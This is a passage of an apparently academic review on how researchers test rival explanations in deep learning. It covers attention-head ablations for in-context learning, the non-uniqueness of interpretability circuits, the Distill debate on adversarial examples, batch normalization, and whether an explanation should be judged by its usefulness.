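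In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in three models they had trained: a standard model with 3 billion parameters, one grown during training by copying its layers, and one that ran a single block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for tasks with examples, and induction heads for the fall in loss.

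They also measured the loss at each position after disabling 9% of the heads. In the standard model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text. But the increase from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, so subtracting the late-token loss from the early-token loss cancels most of it. The increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position. The fall in loss between early and late tokens therefore shows which heads help a model benefit from additional text, and these are not necessarily the heads that matter most for predicting late tokens.

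The models that reused layers depended more on induction heads than the standard model did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. So the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends on the architecture as well as the measure.

### Induction over roles and functions

Some heads have features of both kinds. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", followed by "fork cloud". The correct answer is "fork", and the model got 95% of such problems right.

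Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from one prompt into another in which the same token had a different role. They identified early heads that represent each token's role in the pattern, "symbolic induction heads" that predict the next role, and later heads that retrieve the token with that role. The symbolic induction heads were distinct from ordinary induction heads.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems in which every answer is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. A group of heads adds the extra 1 at the equals sign, and each head contributes a different part of the "+1" function. Like induction, the mechanism continues a pattern from earlier examples, but it carries over a function instead of a token.

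Yin and Steinhardt's induction score measures only token copying. Their results therefore count against literal copying as the main basis of learning from examples, but they don't rule out induction over roles or functions. Olsson and colleagues' fuzzy version of the hypothesis could include these too, but it becomes harder to refute as it allows more kinds of similarity.

### What an ablation can miss

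The effect of disabling a head depends on what replaces its output. Suppose one value in the output is always between 4 and 6. Replacing it with zero gives later layers a value they never received in training, while replacing it with the average, 5, changes it by at most 1. But a head's average output on a single task is its share of that task's function vector, so replacing the output with that average can leave the task information in place. Averaging over many tasks removes more of it. Yin and Steinhardt reached the same conclusion whether they replaced a head's output with an average, zeros or the output of another head, which makes their ranking more credible.

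Olsson and colleagues' method had a different limitation. They kept all attention patterns fixed when they removed a head's output. The early head in an induction circuit matters mainly because it determines where the induction head attends, so their method would make the early head look unimportant.

The choice of control heads can also affect the result. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from its random controls. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) drew its controls at random from each layer, so they could have included induction heads, which would make the difference between disabling induction heads and disabling controls look smaller.

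Heads can also compensate for one another. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that disabling three induction heads improved performance on simple repetition tasks, and that models seemed able to recover from losing some of these heads on tasks involving meaning. By contrast, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that disabling the heads that identify the current context reduced how much the induction heads learned from the prompt.

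Disabling a group of heads can have almost no net effect because two large effects cancel out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) tested three Pythia models on simple rules, such as answering A if two numbers add up to more than 7. Among the heads that responded to the examples, "writers" supported the correct answer and "cancellers" opposed it. In one model, removing the writers lowered the correct answer's advantage by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both barely changed it. The results again depended on the replacement value. Setting the writers' outputs to zero reduced accuracy in every setting, but replacing them with averages increased accuracy on one of the two families of rules.

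Disabling heads in a finished model can't show whether the model needed them earlier in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads take longer to emerge when the context is longer, plausibly because an untrained head spreads its attention over all the tokens, so in a longer text the useful token receives a smaller share and a weaker learning signal. The paper also describes theoretical work in which small transformers learn the mechanism in stages, layer by layer.

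Function-vector heads may likewise need induction heads in order to form, but not in order to work once training is done. Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing this by removing induction heads during training. If function-vector heads then failed to form, induction heads would be necessary for learning the function-vector mechanism, even though a large trained model hardly needs induction heads for these tasks.

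## Can the evidence single out one explanation?

Better experiments can fix problems such as a misleading measure or a poor choice of control heads. It is harder to decide between explanations if several incompatible ones pass every test that researchers accept. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense.

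### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers trained networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to state which part of the network computes the output and which logic gates its neurons carry out.

Some researchers first look for a circuit and then interpret it. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and kept those that got every answer right. They then listed the logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations.

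Other researchers started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that represent its intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which replace a value in one run with the corresponding value from another. Suppose the algorithm takes two bits, computes "at least one is 1" and "not both are 1", and outputs 1 if both statements are true. On the inputs 0 and 0, "at least one is 1" is false, so the algorithm outputs 0. If a researcher replaces that value with the one from a run on 0 and 1, where the statement is true, the algorithm outputs 1. If a neuron represents "at least one is 1", copying its activation from the second run into the first should make the network output 1 too. A match passed only if the network and the algorithm agreed for every pair of runs.

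In the XOR network, 85 circuits got every answer right, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each and 45,543 in total. When Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to neurons. They found more explanations in larger networks. When they searched for circuits first, the median rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem of multiple explanations.

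One neuron from another XOR network shows how the ambiguity arises:

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Value with a cut-off of −0.003 | Value with a cut-off of 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Between the two cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. Another neuron in the same layer has the same two readings. XOR is true when "not both" holds and "neither" doesn't, so one of these neurons has to compute "not both" and the other "neither", but the activations don't determine which is which. Together with similar choices in later neurons, this gives a single circuit 24 interpretations.

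Part of this ambiguity comes from requiring every feature to be 0 or 1. The neuron's activation falls as the number of ones rises, and a description with three values would cover both readings. Wu and colleagues merged the coset and representation accounts similarly, by describing all the values a neuron takes.

### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in the language model GPT-2, which handles far more than XOR's four possible inputs. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. They found one circuit for this task, then searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first one's edges, which are connections between components. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time with all other edges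 switched off. They shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits.

Chen and colleagues attributed this to many components pushing the answer in the same direction. Suppose the right name needs a lead of 5, and 20 edges each add 1 to its score. Any five of these edges are enough, so there are 15,504 possible five-edge circuits. Chen and colleagues proved a general version for networks in which the contributions of edges roughly add up.

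The experiment shows that each circuit can do the task alone. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses both, because choosing among tens of thousands of edges to maximize accuracy is a kind of training and could produce a working circuit that the full model doesn't rely on.

Chen and colleagues also argued that no edge is indispensable. They found a circuit of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time, and removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they removed all three from their earlier circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. A new search that excluded the three edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues found good circuits without these edges only after splitting the task by the order of the names. For the task as a whole, good circuits seem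 to share these three edges.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar pattern among neurons. Small language models answered two-step questions, such as one going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made the model prefer "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been surer, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

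### Different circuits from the same method

A search can also return different circuits because its estimates are noisy. More data would reduce the noise but wouldn't help researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, they redrew the examples from the same dataset 100 times, so that some appeared repeatedly and others not at all, and searched for a circuit each time. In others, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. Overlap here means the edges two circuits share, divided by all the edges in either:

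| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same dataset | 56% | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% | 15% |

The settings also affected which circuit was found. On a task that asked for a later year than the one in the prompt, two circuits found with different values of two settings had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on about a fifth of the inputs.

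A circuit that disagrees with its model on 44% of inputs is a poor explanation, so much of this variation is between poor estimates rather than equally good rivals. Some of the noise also comes from approximating the effect of each edge. When the researchers calculated these effects exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean, but with a common approximation it was often larger than the mean. They acknowledged that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

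In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much two competent analysts could disagree if both made defensible choices. The study used GPT-2 small and the task with two names, and varied seven choices, including the search objective, the performance measure and what replaces a removed edge. Mahale took every option from published code and fixed the analysis plan in advance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit that met the threshold. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

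The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and the statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common to a few components in late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so the search finds real information.

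Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable in function, by checking whether they were right on the same examples. Cohen's kappa corrects such agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples. Chance alone would give about 59.7%, so κ was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not interchangeable.

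That conclusion is right for the whole collection, but it doesn't show that the model contains many different mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the two names. We shouldn't expect two circuits that fail at the task to agree. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. Their low κ means they made their few mistakes on different examples, which is little evidence about how they reached the right answers.

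### Circuits with a stability guarantee

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix that works with any search method. In its standard setting for images, the procedure deletes each example with 60% probability, searches for a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if the search selects it in more than 95% of runs. If the search leaves it out in more than 95% of runs, the procedure certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the component is left undecided and omitted from the circuit.

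The guarantee follows from the deletions. If someone changes one example, 60% of runs delete that example anyway and give the same result as before. The change can affect at most 40% of runs, so a component that the search selected in 95% of them remains in at least 55%, still a majority. In general, the guarantee covers

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements, where p is the probability of deletion, τ is the required share of runs and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Deleting 90% of the examples raises it to 5 but leaves the search with much less data.

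The theorem states that a certified decision stays the same, which is slightly more than this argument supports. A component that drops to 55% of runs still has a majority but misses the 95% threshold, so the procedure would make no decision about it.

For ImageNet photographs, certified circuits were also about half the size of ordinary circuits and classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. On three language tasks, they matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

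Stability can't prove that a circuit reflects a concept, although Anani and colleagues wrote that their circuits "provably reflect the concept". Suppose a network has two identical neurons and gives the right answer if either is active. A search that always breaks ties by choosing the neuron listed first would return the same circuit every time and receive a perfect certificate, even though the other neuron would explain the answer equally well.

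### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In their study of Boolean networks, Méloux and colleagues asked whether an explanation needs to be unique. They gave the example of classical mechanics, where physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If several explanations let researchers predict and control a network equally well, researchers could use whichever is most convenient.

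This position gives up the claim that an explanation describes how the network really works. It is also justified only for the cases that have been tested. The two versions of mechanics always make the same predictions, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations fitting the existing data equally well can make different predictions on new data. Control can also fail, because someone who knew of only one of the two identical neurons in the earlier network could disable it and find the behaviour unchanged.

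### One algorithm under several descriptions

Some apparent rivals differ only in wording. In the XOR network from the table, four formulas passed the interchange tests. One computes "not both, and at least one", and another computes "not (both or neither)". These two are logically equivalent, and they use the same neurons because a neuron that represents "both" also represents "not both" if one swaps 0 and 1. The other two are equivalent to each other in the same way and only add a redundant step. But the algorithm's location was still ambiguous, since either of two neurons could represent "at least one".

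Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence of either rare or common words. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but circuits for one group of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Copying activations between sequences of rare and common words also showed that the models represented the two kinds of word interchangeably.

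The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two rules. In the language models, the tests could still have missed an accuracy difference of one or two percentage points, or specialization within a single component.

Anyone who defends explanations in this way has to accept that a circuit's exact edges reveal little about the mechanism. They also have to show the equivalence case by case, as Makou and colleagues did, because a broad enough description can make almost any two accounts agree. The template that covered both the Clock and the Pizza had this weakness.

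### Stricter criteria

Researchers could also demand more of an explanation, for instance that it use as few components as possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which common search methods miss the smallest circuit. Three neurons receive an input x between 0 and 1. Each passes it on unchanged, and the network adds the outputs of the first and third neurons and subtracts that of the second:

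x − x + x = x

Removing any one of the three neurons changes the answer to 0 or 2x, so a search that removes one neuron at a time stops immediately and keeps all three. But the first neuron alone gives the right answer, and so does the third. Even a perfect search for the smallest circuit would therefore find two circuits of one neuron each.

Richer interventions are more promising. A researcher could switch each of the two identical neurons on and off separately and find that either is enough to produce the behaviour. The explanation "the network needs at least one of them" would then fit the results better than either one-neuron explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this approach when several parts of a network can each produce the behaviour.

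A well-chosen control can also rule out a weak explanation. Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal lowered a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that the neurons carried information about the particular country.

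Those who call for stricter criteria concede that the current ones are too weak. If so, findings that rest on them need retesting. The coset account, for example, needed retesting after a network that didn't fit it gave similar results in the account's causal tests. Stricter criteria still might not leave exactly one explanation.

### From circuits to causes

All these studies examine which parts of a trained network produce an answer, and how, so they are most directly relevant to the work on modular addition and permutations and to the ranking of attention heads. For example, Yin and Steinhardt showed that disabling function-vector heads harms in-context learning, but they did not rule out that another group of heads could support it.

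Disputes about why grokking is delayed, or why tiny perturbations fool classifiers, concern causes that should operate in many networks, so an explanation that fits only one network can be ruled out. Researchers can also often change a proposed cause without knowing which circuit a network uses. For example, when Prieto and colleagues repaired the softmax, networks that would not otherwise have grokked did so. The 45,543 interpretations of one XOR network therefore don't imply a similar number of viable theories of grokking.

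According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whether the evidence can single out an explanation depends on which questions researchers ask of a system, and answering the same questions more precisely doesn't help. When Truong and colleagues held the weight norm high, they also enlarged the network's output, so the result fitted three accounts of grokking. More runs would have measured the delay before the network generalizes more precisely, but wouldn't have distinguished between those accounts. Their networks with layer normalization were more informative because they separated the weight norm from the size of the output.

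Several causes can each be enough to produce adversarial examples. Overfitting was enough in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, and superposition was enough in toy networks, so it makes little sense to ask for the one correct explanation. Researchers can ask how much each cause contributes in an ordinary image classifier, but they can't yet control superposition there.

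## How researchers have weighed explanations: surveys, public debate and position papers

An experiment can change a field's opinion only if other researchers notice it and accept its implications. Surveys, published replies and position papers partly show whether this has happened. The record is fullest for adversarial examples, because researchers have been listing their possible causes for about a decade.

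### What the surveys list

The survey *Adversarial Examples*, which covers papers published before November 2017, treats the cause of adversarial examples as an open question. Some of the hypotheses it lists attribute them to the data, because training sets miss rare cases or because a robust model needs far more examples than an ordinary one. Others attribute them to the model, which may be too linear or not flexible enough. A few imply that no classifier can be robust on some kinds of data.

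The survey mostly lists these ideas side by side. For example, it presents low flexibility as contrary to the linearity explanation, but linear classifiers are very inflexible, so the two hypotheses may describe the same weakness.

Serban and colleagues went further in 2020 and reported which explanations other researchers had disputed. They wrote that Goodfellow and colleagues had refuted the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, that Tanay and Griffin claimed to have refuted the linearity explanation, and that Justin Gilmer and colleagues had refuted the idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. But Serban and colleagues themselves found too little evidence to reject linearity, asked for more data on whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and wrote that it was still unsettled whether they occupy small or large regions.

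The refutations were limited in scope. Gilmer and colleagues used an artificial dataset, so their result doesn't show what happens with photographs. Tanay and Griffin showed that linearity isn't enough to cause adversarial examples, but it could still contribute to them.

Serban and colleagues also described a more direct test by Izmailov and colleagues. According to the boundary tilting explanation, adversarial examples arise from directions in which the data hardly vary, so Izmailov and colleagues removed the features that varied least. This barely improved robustness, while removing features with low mutual information (a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another) had a much larger effect. The result counts against boundary tilting in its simplest form, but Serban and colleagues did not mention it when they summed up the evidence.

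| Account | Survey of work up to 2017 | Serban and colleagues (2020) | Work from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Listed, with objections | Challenged but not rejected | Still cited, as a primary cause or as one of several |
| Boundary close to the data | Listed for linear classifiers | Considered compatible with linearity | Still cited as one of several causes |
| Off the manifold | Listed as a difference in distribution | No evidence for it | Salvatore and colleagues call it incomplete |
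| Non-robust features | Not yet proposed | Presented as an established result | Crawford and colleagues measured how much it explains |
| Superposition | Not yet proposed | Not yet proposed | Tested in toy networks and, less directly, in image classifiers |

The list of proposed explanations has mostly grown. Recent papers contain many experiments, but researchers usually design them to test their own proposal. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, measured class regions in detail but relied on argument to dismiss the off-manifold and non-robust features accounts. Crawford and colleagues are an exception, because their measurements could have supported either the features account or the bugs account.

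### How a claim outlived its correction

In the abstract of their May 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues state that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed" to non-robust features. Replying in the Distill debate that August, the same team, listed as Engstrom and colleagues, claimed only that non-robust features are at least partly responsible, and promised to clarify this in the paper. They also said it was possible that only certain architectures can learn the features that cause adversarial examples.

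The survey by Serban and colleagues appeared ten months later. It says Ilyas and colleagues showed that "adversarial examples are a consequence of non-robust features", without adding "partly". Serban and colleagues may have written that sentence before August 2019, but their readers would still have learned only the stronger claim.

Nakkiran had to modify the standard attack to keep it from using features, which is a reason to keep emphasizing them. But an attacker can make the same modification, and Crawford and colleagues later found that even standard attacks mostly exploit bugs when the allowed perturbation is very small.

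### Distill's experiment with public debate

Ferenc Huszár, who discusses papers on his blog, had suggested that Distill publish discussion articles. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the journal had wanted to try this for several years. The editors Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert organized the first one, on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. They invited comments from researchers who were already investigating the paper's results and from other experts. Distill published the comments together with responses from Ilyas and colleagues three months after the paper.

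The organizers were particularly concerned about whether the results would hold up. Researchers who study adversarial examples have to both attack and defend networks, and even careful researchers can accidentally use too weak an attack and wrongly conclude that a network is robust. Ilyas and colleagues had released their code, models and datasets, which made checking much easier. Some commenters spent weeks repeating experiments and designing new ones, and no attempt to replicate the results failed. Commenters also changed their minds about non-robust features as their results came in, some more than once.

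The paper by Ilyas and colleagues also went through ordinary peer review at the NeurIPS conference. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, all the reviewers agreed early on the paper's merits and originality. NeurIPS had to decide whether to accept the paper, while the Distill commenters examined what its experiments implied, and it was their comments that led the authors to clarify their claims.

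The format had limits too. The editors chose the commenters, so the six comments don't show what the whole field thought. Every exchange ended with a reply from the paper's authors, and nobody ruled on the remaining disputes, such as how to define a non-robust feature.

In July 2021, the journal Distill announced a one-year hiatus (Distill, 2021), which it now describes as indefinite. Its editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. They also found it hard to mentor authors whose work they might have to reject, and critics objected that the journal published too many articles by its own editors. By then, the editors doubted that a journal was the best way to support this kind of work, and they expected most authors to publish it themselves.

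None of these reasons counts against public debate. The editors had concluded from their discussion articles that reviewers will put in "orders of magnitude more energy" if a paper matters to the community and others will see the review as a scientific contribution, so they suggested focusing review on important and controversial papers. But according to Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), nothing has replaced the journal.

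### An explanation that lost ground

One explanation of why batch normalization works lost ground after researchers tested it directly. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the method in 2015 to make deep networks train faster. It standardizes a unit's values across a small batch of training examples. If the values are 4, 6 and 8, it subtracts their average, 6, and divides by their standard deviation, about 1.6, which gives −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then applies a scale and offset that it learns during training.

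Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization helps because it reduces a problem they called internal covariate shift. As a network trains, its early layers keep changing, which changes the distribution of inputs to each later layer.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation that batch normalization helps training by keeping the inputs to later layers stable. After each batch normalization layer, they added random noise whose average and spread changed at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy networks still trained almost as well as those with ordinary batch normalization, and better than those without it.

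If batch normalization worked by stabilizing these distributions, making them unstable again should have removed most of the benefit. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that the method makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so each gradient stays reliable over a longer step. The noise experiment is stronger evidence against the old explanation than for the new one, because other effects of batch normalization could also persist despite the noise.

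The dispute over batch normalization was easier to resolve than the one over adversarial examples. Ioffe and Szegedy had named one main cause, and other researchers could reintroduce it while still using the method meant to remove it. Nobody can yet do the same with superposition in an ordinary image classifier. All four researchers behind the batch normalization study also worked on the non-robust features paper, which again tested a proposed cause by changing it.

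Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that papers often present speculation as if it were explanation. They used internal covariate shift as an example. Ioffe and Szegedy had not specified how to measure the shift, which made their claim hard to check, and later papers repeated the claim as fact.

Some researchers have since separated the two more carefully. Olsson and colleagues graded their arguments about induction heads separately for small and large models. But according to Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, several plausible explanations still often fit the same behaviour of a network, and researchers propose many of them only after seeing the results. Nguyen attributes this partly to the difficulty of telling whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the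 training process or the data. Deep learning research also tends to start with a reproducible result and explore from there, rather than with a prediction to test.

### Should usefulness decide?

Some researchers question whether every surprising behaviour needs its own explanation. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, discussed three phenomena that attract much research but seldom appear in practical systems: grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis. In double descent, a model's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets larger. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that could learn the task equally well by itself. At the 2024 NeurIPS conference, 149 papers mentioned at least one of the three.

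Jeffares and van der Schaar distinguished narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which researchers fit to one phenomenon after the fact, from broad explanatory theories of how networks learn in general. They considered double descent valuable because it challenged a broad theory, the traditional view that making a model ever more complex eventually makes its predictions worse. Whether that view holds matters to an engineer deciding if a larger model is worth the cost.

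They invented an absurd hypothesis as an example of a narrow one. They rounded a network's parameters to whole numbers and counted how many were prime. This count, which requires no test labels, closely followed test performance in both grokking and double descent. They then jokingly suggested that training favours prime parameters because of "hidden arithmetic symmetries" in the data.

The real reason is the size of the parameters. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network whose parameters are all close to zero has no primes. In the grokking experiment, the parameters started small and grew later in training, around when test accuracy rose. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also had more parameters to count.

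The joke is a good warning about correlations but a weaker argument for judging explanations by their usefulness, because a simple intervention shows that the prime-number theory names a false cause, whether or not it is useful. In a network with ReLU units, one can double the weights into a hidden unit that has no bias and halve the weights out of it without changing the network's outputs. If an incoming weight rises from 1.2 to 2.4, its rounded value changes from 1 to 2, so the network gains a prime but performs the same.

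Jeffares and van der Schaar gave an example of a true but unhelpful explanation. Anyone with a network's parameters and training data can calculate every activation, gradient and update. These calculations describe any phenomenon in the network exactly, including grokking, but they offer no general principle that would help someone train another network.

The history of batch normalization shows a risk in relying on usefulness. Internal covariate shift was a very useful idea because it led to a method that engineers adopted widely, but the explanation failed a direct test. Jeffares and van der Schaar could reply that they want researchers to consider both accuracy and usefulness. They also anticipated the objection that nobody can know in advance which explanation will be useful. They answered that such estimates are noisy but better than chance, and that researchers already make them whenever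 they choose a project.

Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument applies much more to grokking than to adversarial examples or in-context learning. They wrote that grokking seldom appears outside small algorithmic datasets unless researchers start with greatly enlarged weights. This fits a later result by Chou and colleagues, who removed the delay in one image task by using normal weights and more data. Adversarial examples and in-context learning, by contrast, occur in systems that people use. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that even a narrow explanation of such phenomena can be worth having.

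### The case for small puzzles

Jeffares and van der Schaar wanted researchers to keep studying the puzzles. Small experiments are cheap, require little specialist knowledge and are simple enough to analyse mathematically. They can also reveal problems that matter elsewhere. For example, Prieto and colleagues found a numerical fault in the softmax while studying grokking.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) made a stronger case for simple models in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*. They compared such models to those of physicists, who ignore most of a system's details to find the principle behind its behaviour. They recommended starting with networks that have several layers but no non-linear units such as ReLUs.

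The simplest example multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has to learn a target value S for their product. If the inputs have a variance of 1, gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = −b(ab − S), db/dt = −a(ab − S)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight. If S is 1 and both weights start at 0.01, each initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. When both reach 0.5, the rate is 0.375, nearly 40 times as high. The product therefore stays near zero for some time, then rises rapidly and reaches half the target at t = 4.6. A model with a single weight that starts at zero learns fastest at the beginning and reaches half the target by t = 0.7.

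Nam and colleagues used this feedback between layers to explain several phenomena, including abilities that seem to appear suddenly during training. For grokking, they considered the size of the initial weights relative to the target. If the weights are relatively large, tiny adjustments can fit the training data and the feedback hardly starts, so the network stays lazy. Smaller initial weights or a larger target should therefore shorten the delay, as Kumar and colleagues had found.

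This seems to be the kind of broad theory that Jeffares and van der Schaar asked for, even though it comes from a toy model. But Nam and colleagues equate grokking with the transition from lazy to rich training, and the evidence doesn't support that as a general claim, because linear regression with weight decay also improves late on test data despite having no second layer to provide feedback. Nam and colleagues acknowledged a different limitation, that some phenomena may depend on non-linear units, and replied that researchers do not yet know how much the simpler models can explain.

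### What researchers get credit for

Several of these sources suggest why researchers so seldom test rival explanations against each other. Jeffares and van der Schaar found "limited effort to compare and contrast different perspectives" in work on phenomena such as grokking. They recommended that researchers report negative results, register predictions in advance and state which claims are speculative. They also wanted journals and conferences to give more credit for cataloguing when a phenomenon occurs, since researchers writing new papers often have to reproduce it from scratch. They conceded that their view of typical papers was subjective.

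Improvements in performance are also easier to measure than improvements in understanding. At the 2017 NeurIPS conference, Google Brain organized three competitions that gave every attack and defence a score. *Adversarial Examples* recommends more benchmarks of this kind because most researchers had not released their code, and some had reached different conclusions only because their settings differed. Nguyen adds that researchers can often improve a network by making it larger and training it on more data, which reduces the practical need to explain how it works.

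This makes it plausible that researchers have more to gain from proposing a new defence or explanation than from testing someone else's, but these sources give opinions and examples and do not measure how incentives affect what researchers choose to study. Some replications in this field fit the idea, because they came with something new. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison between in-context learning and finetuning but also proposed a new form of gradient descent. Crawford and colleagues repeated the robust-dataset experiment in a paper that introduced a new measure.

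In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want to make such checks worthwhile on their own. They note that replications, negative results and small corrections often don't fit into a paper, so they end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never find them. They propose a public platform where researchers could post and discuss such results at any time, and eventually turn what they learn into shared guidelines. They compare these guidelines with existing standards in biology, medicine and software engineering, but warn against using the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct.

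Lan and colleagues' main example is the dispute over how networks combine permutations. They argue that the two original papers, both peer-reviewed, were hard to compare because their methods were inconsistent. That seems to be only part of the reason, since both groups used the same architecture and task. A public platform might have alerted other researchers to the contradiction sooner, but someone would still have had to find the structure that reconciled the two accounts.
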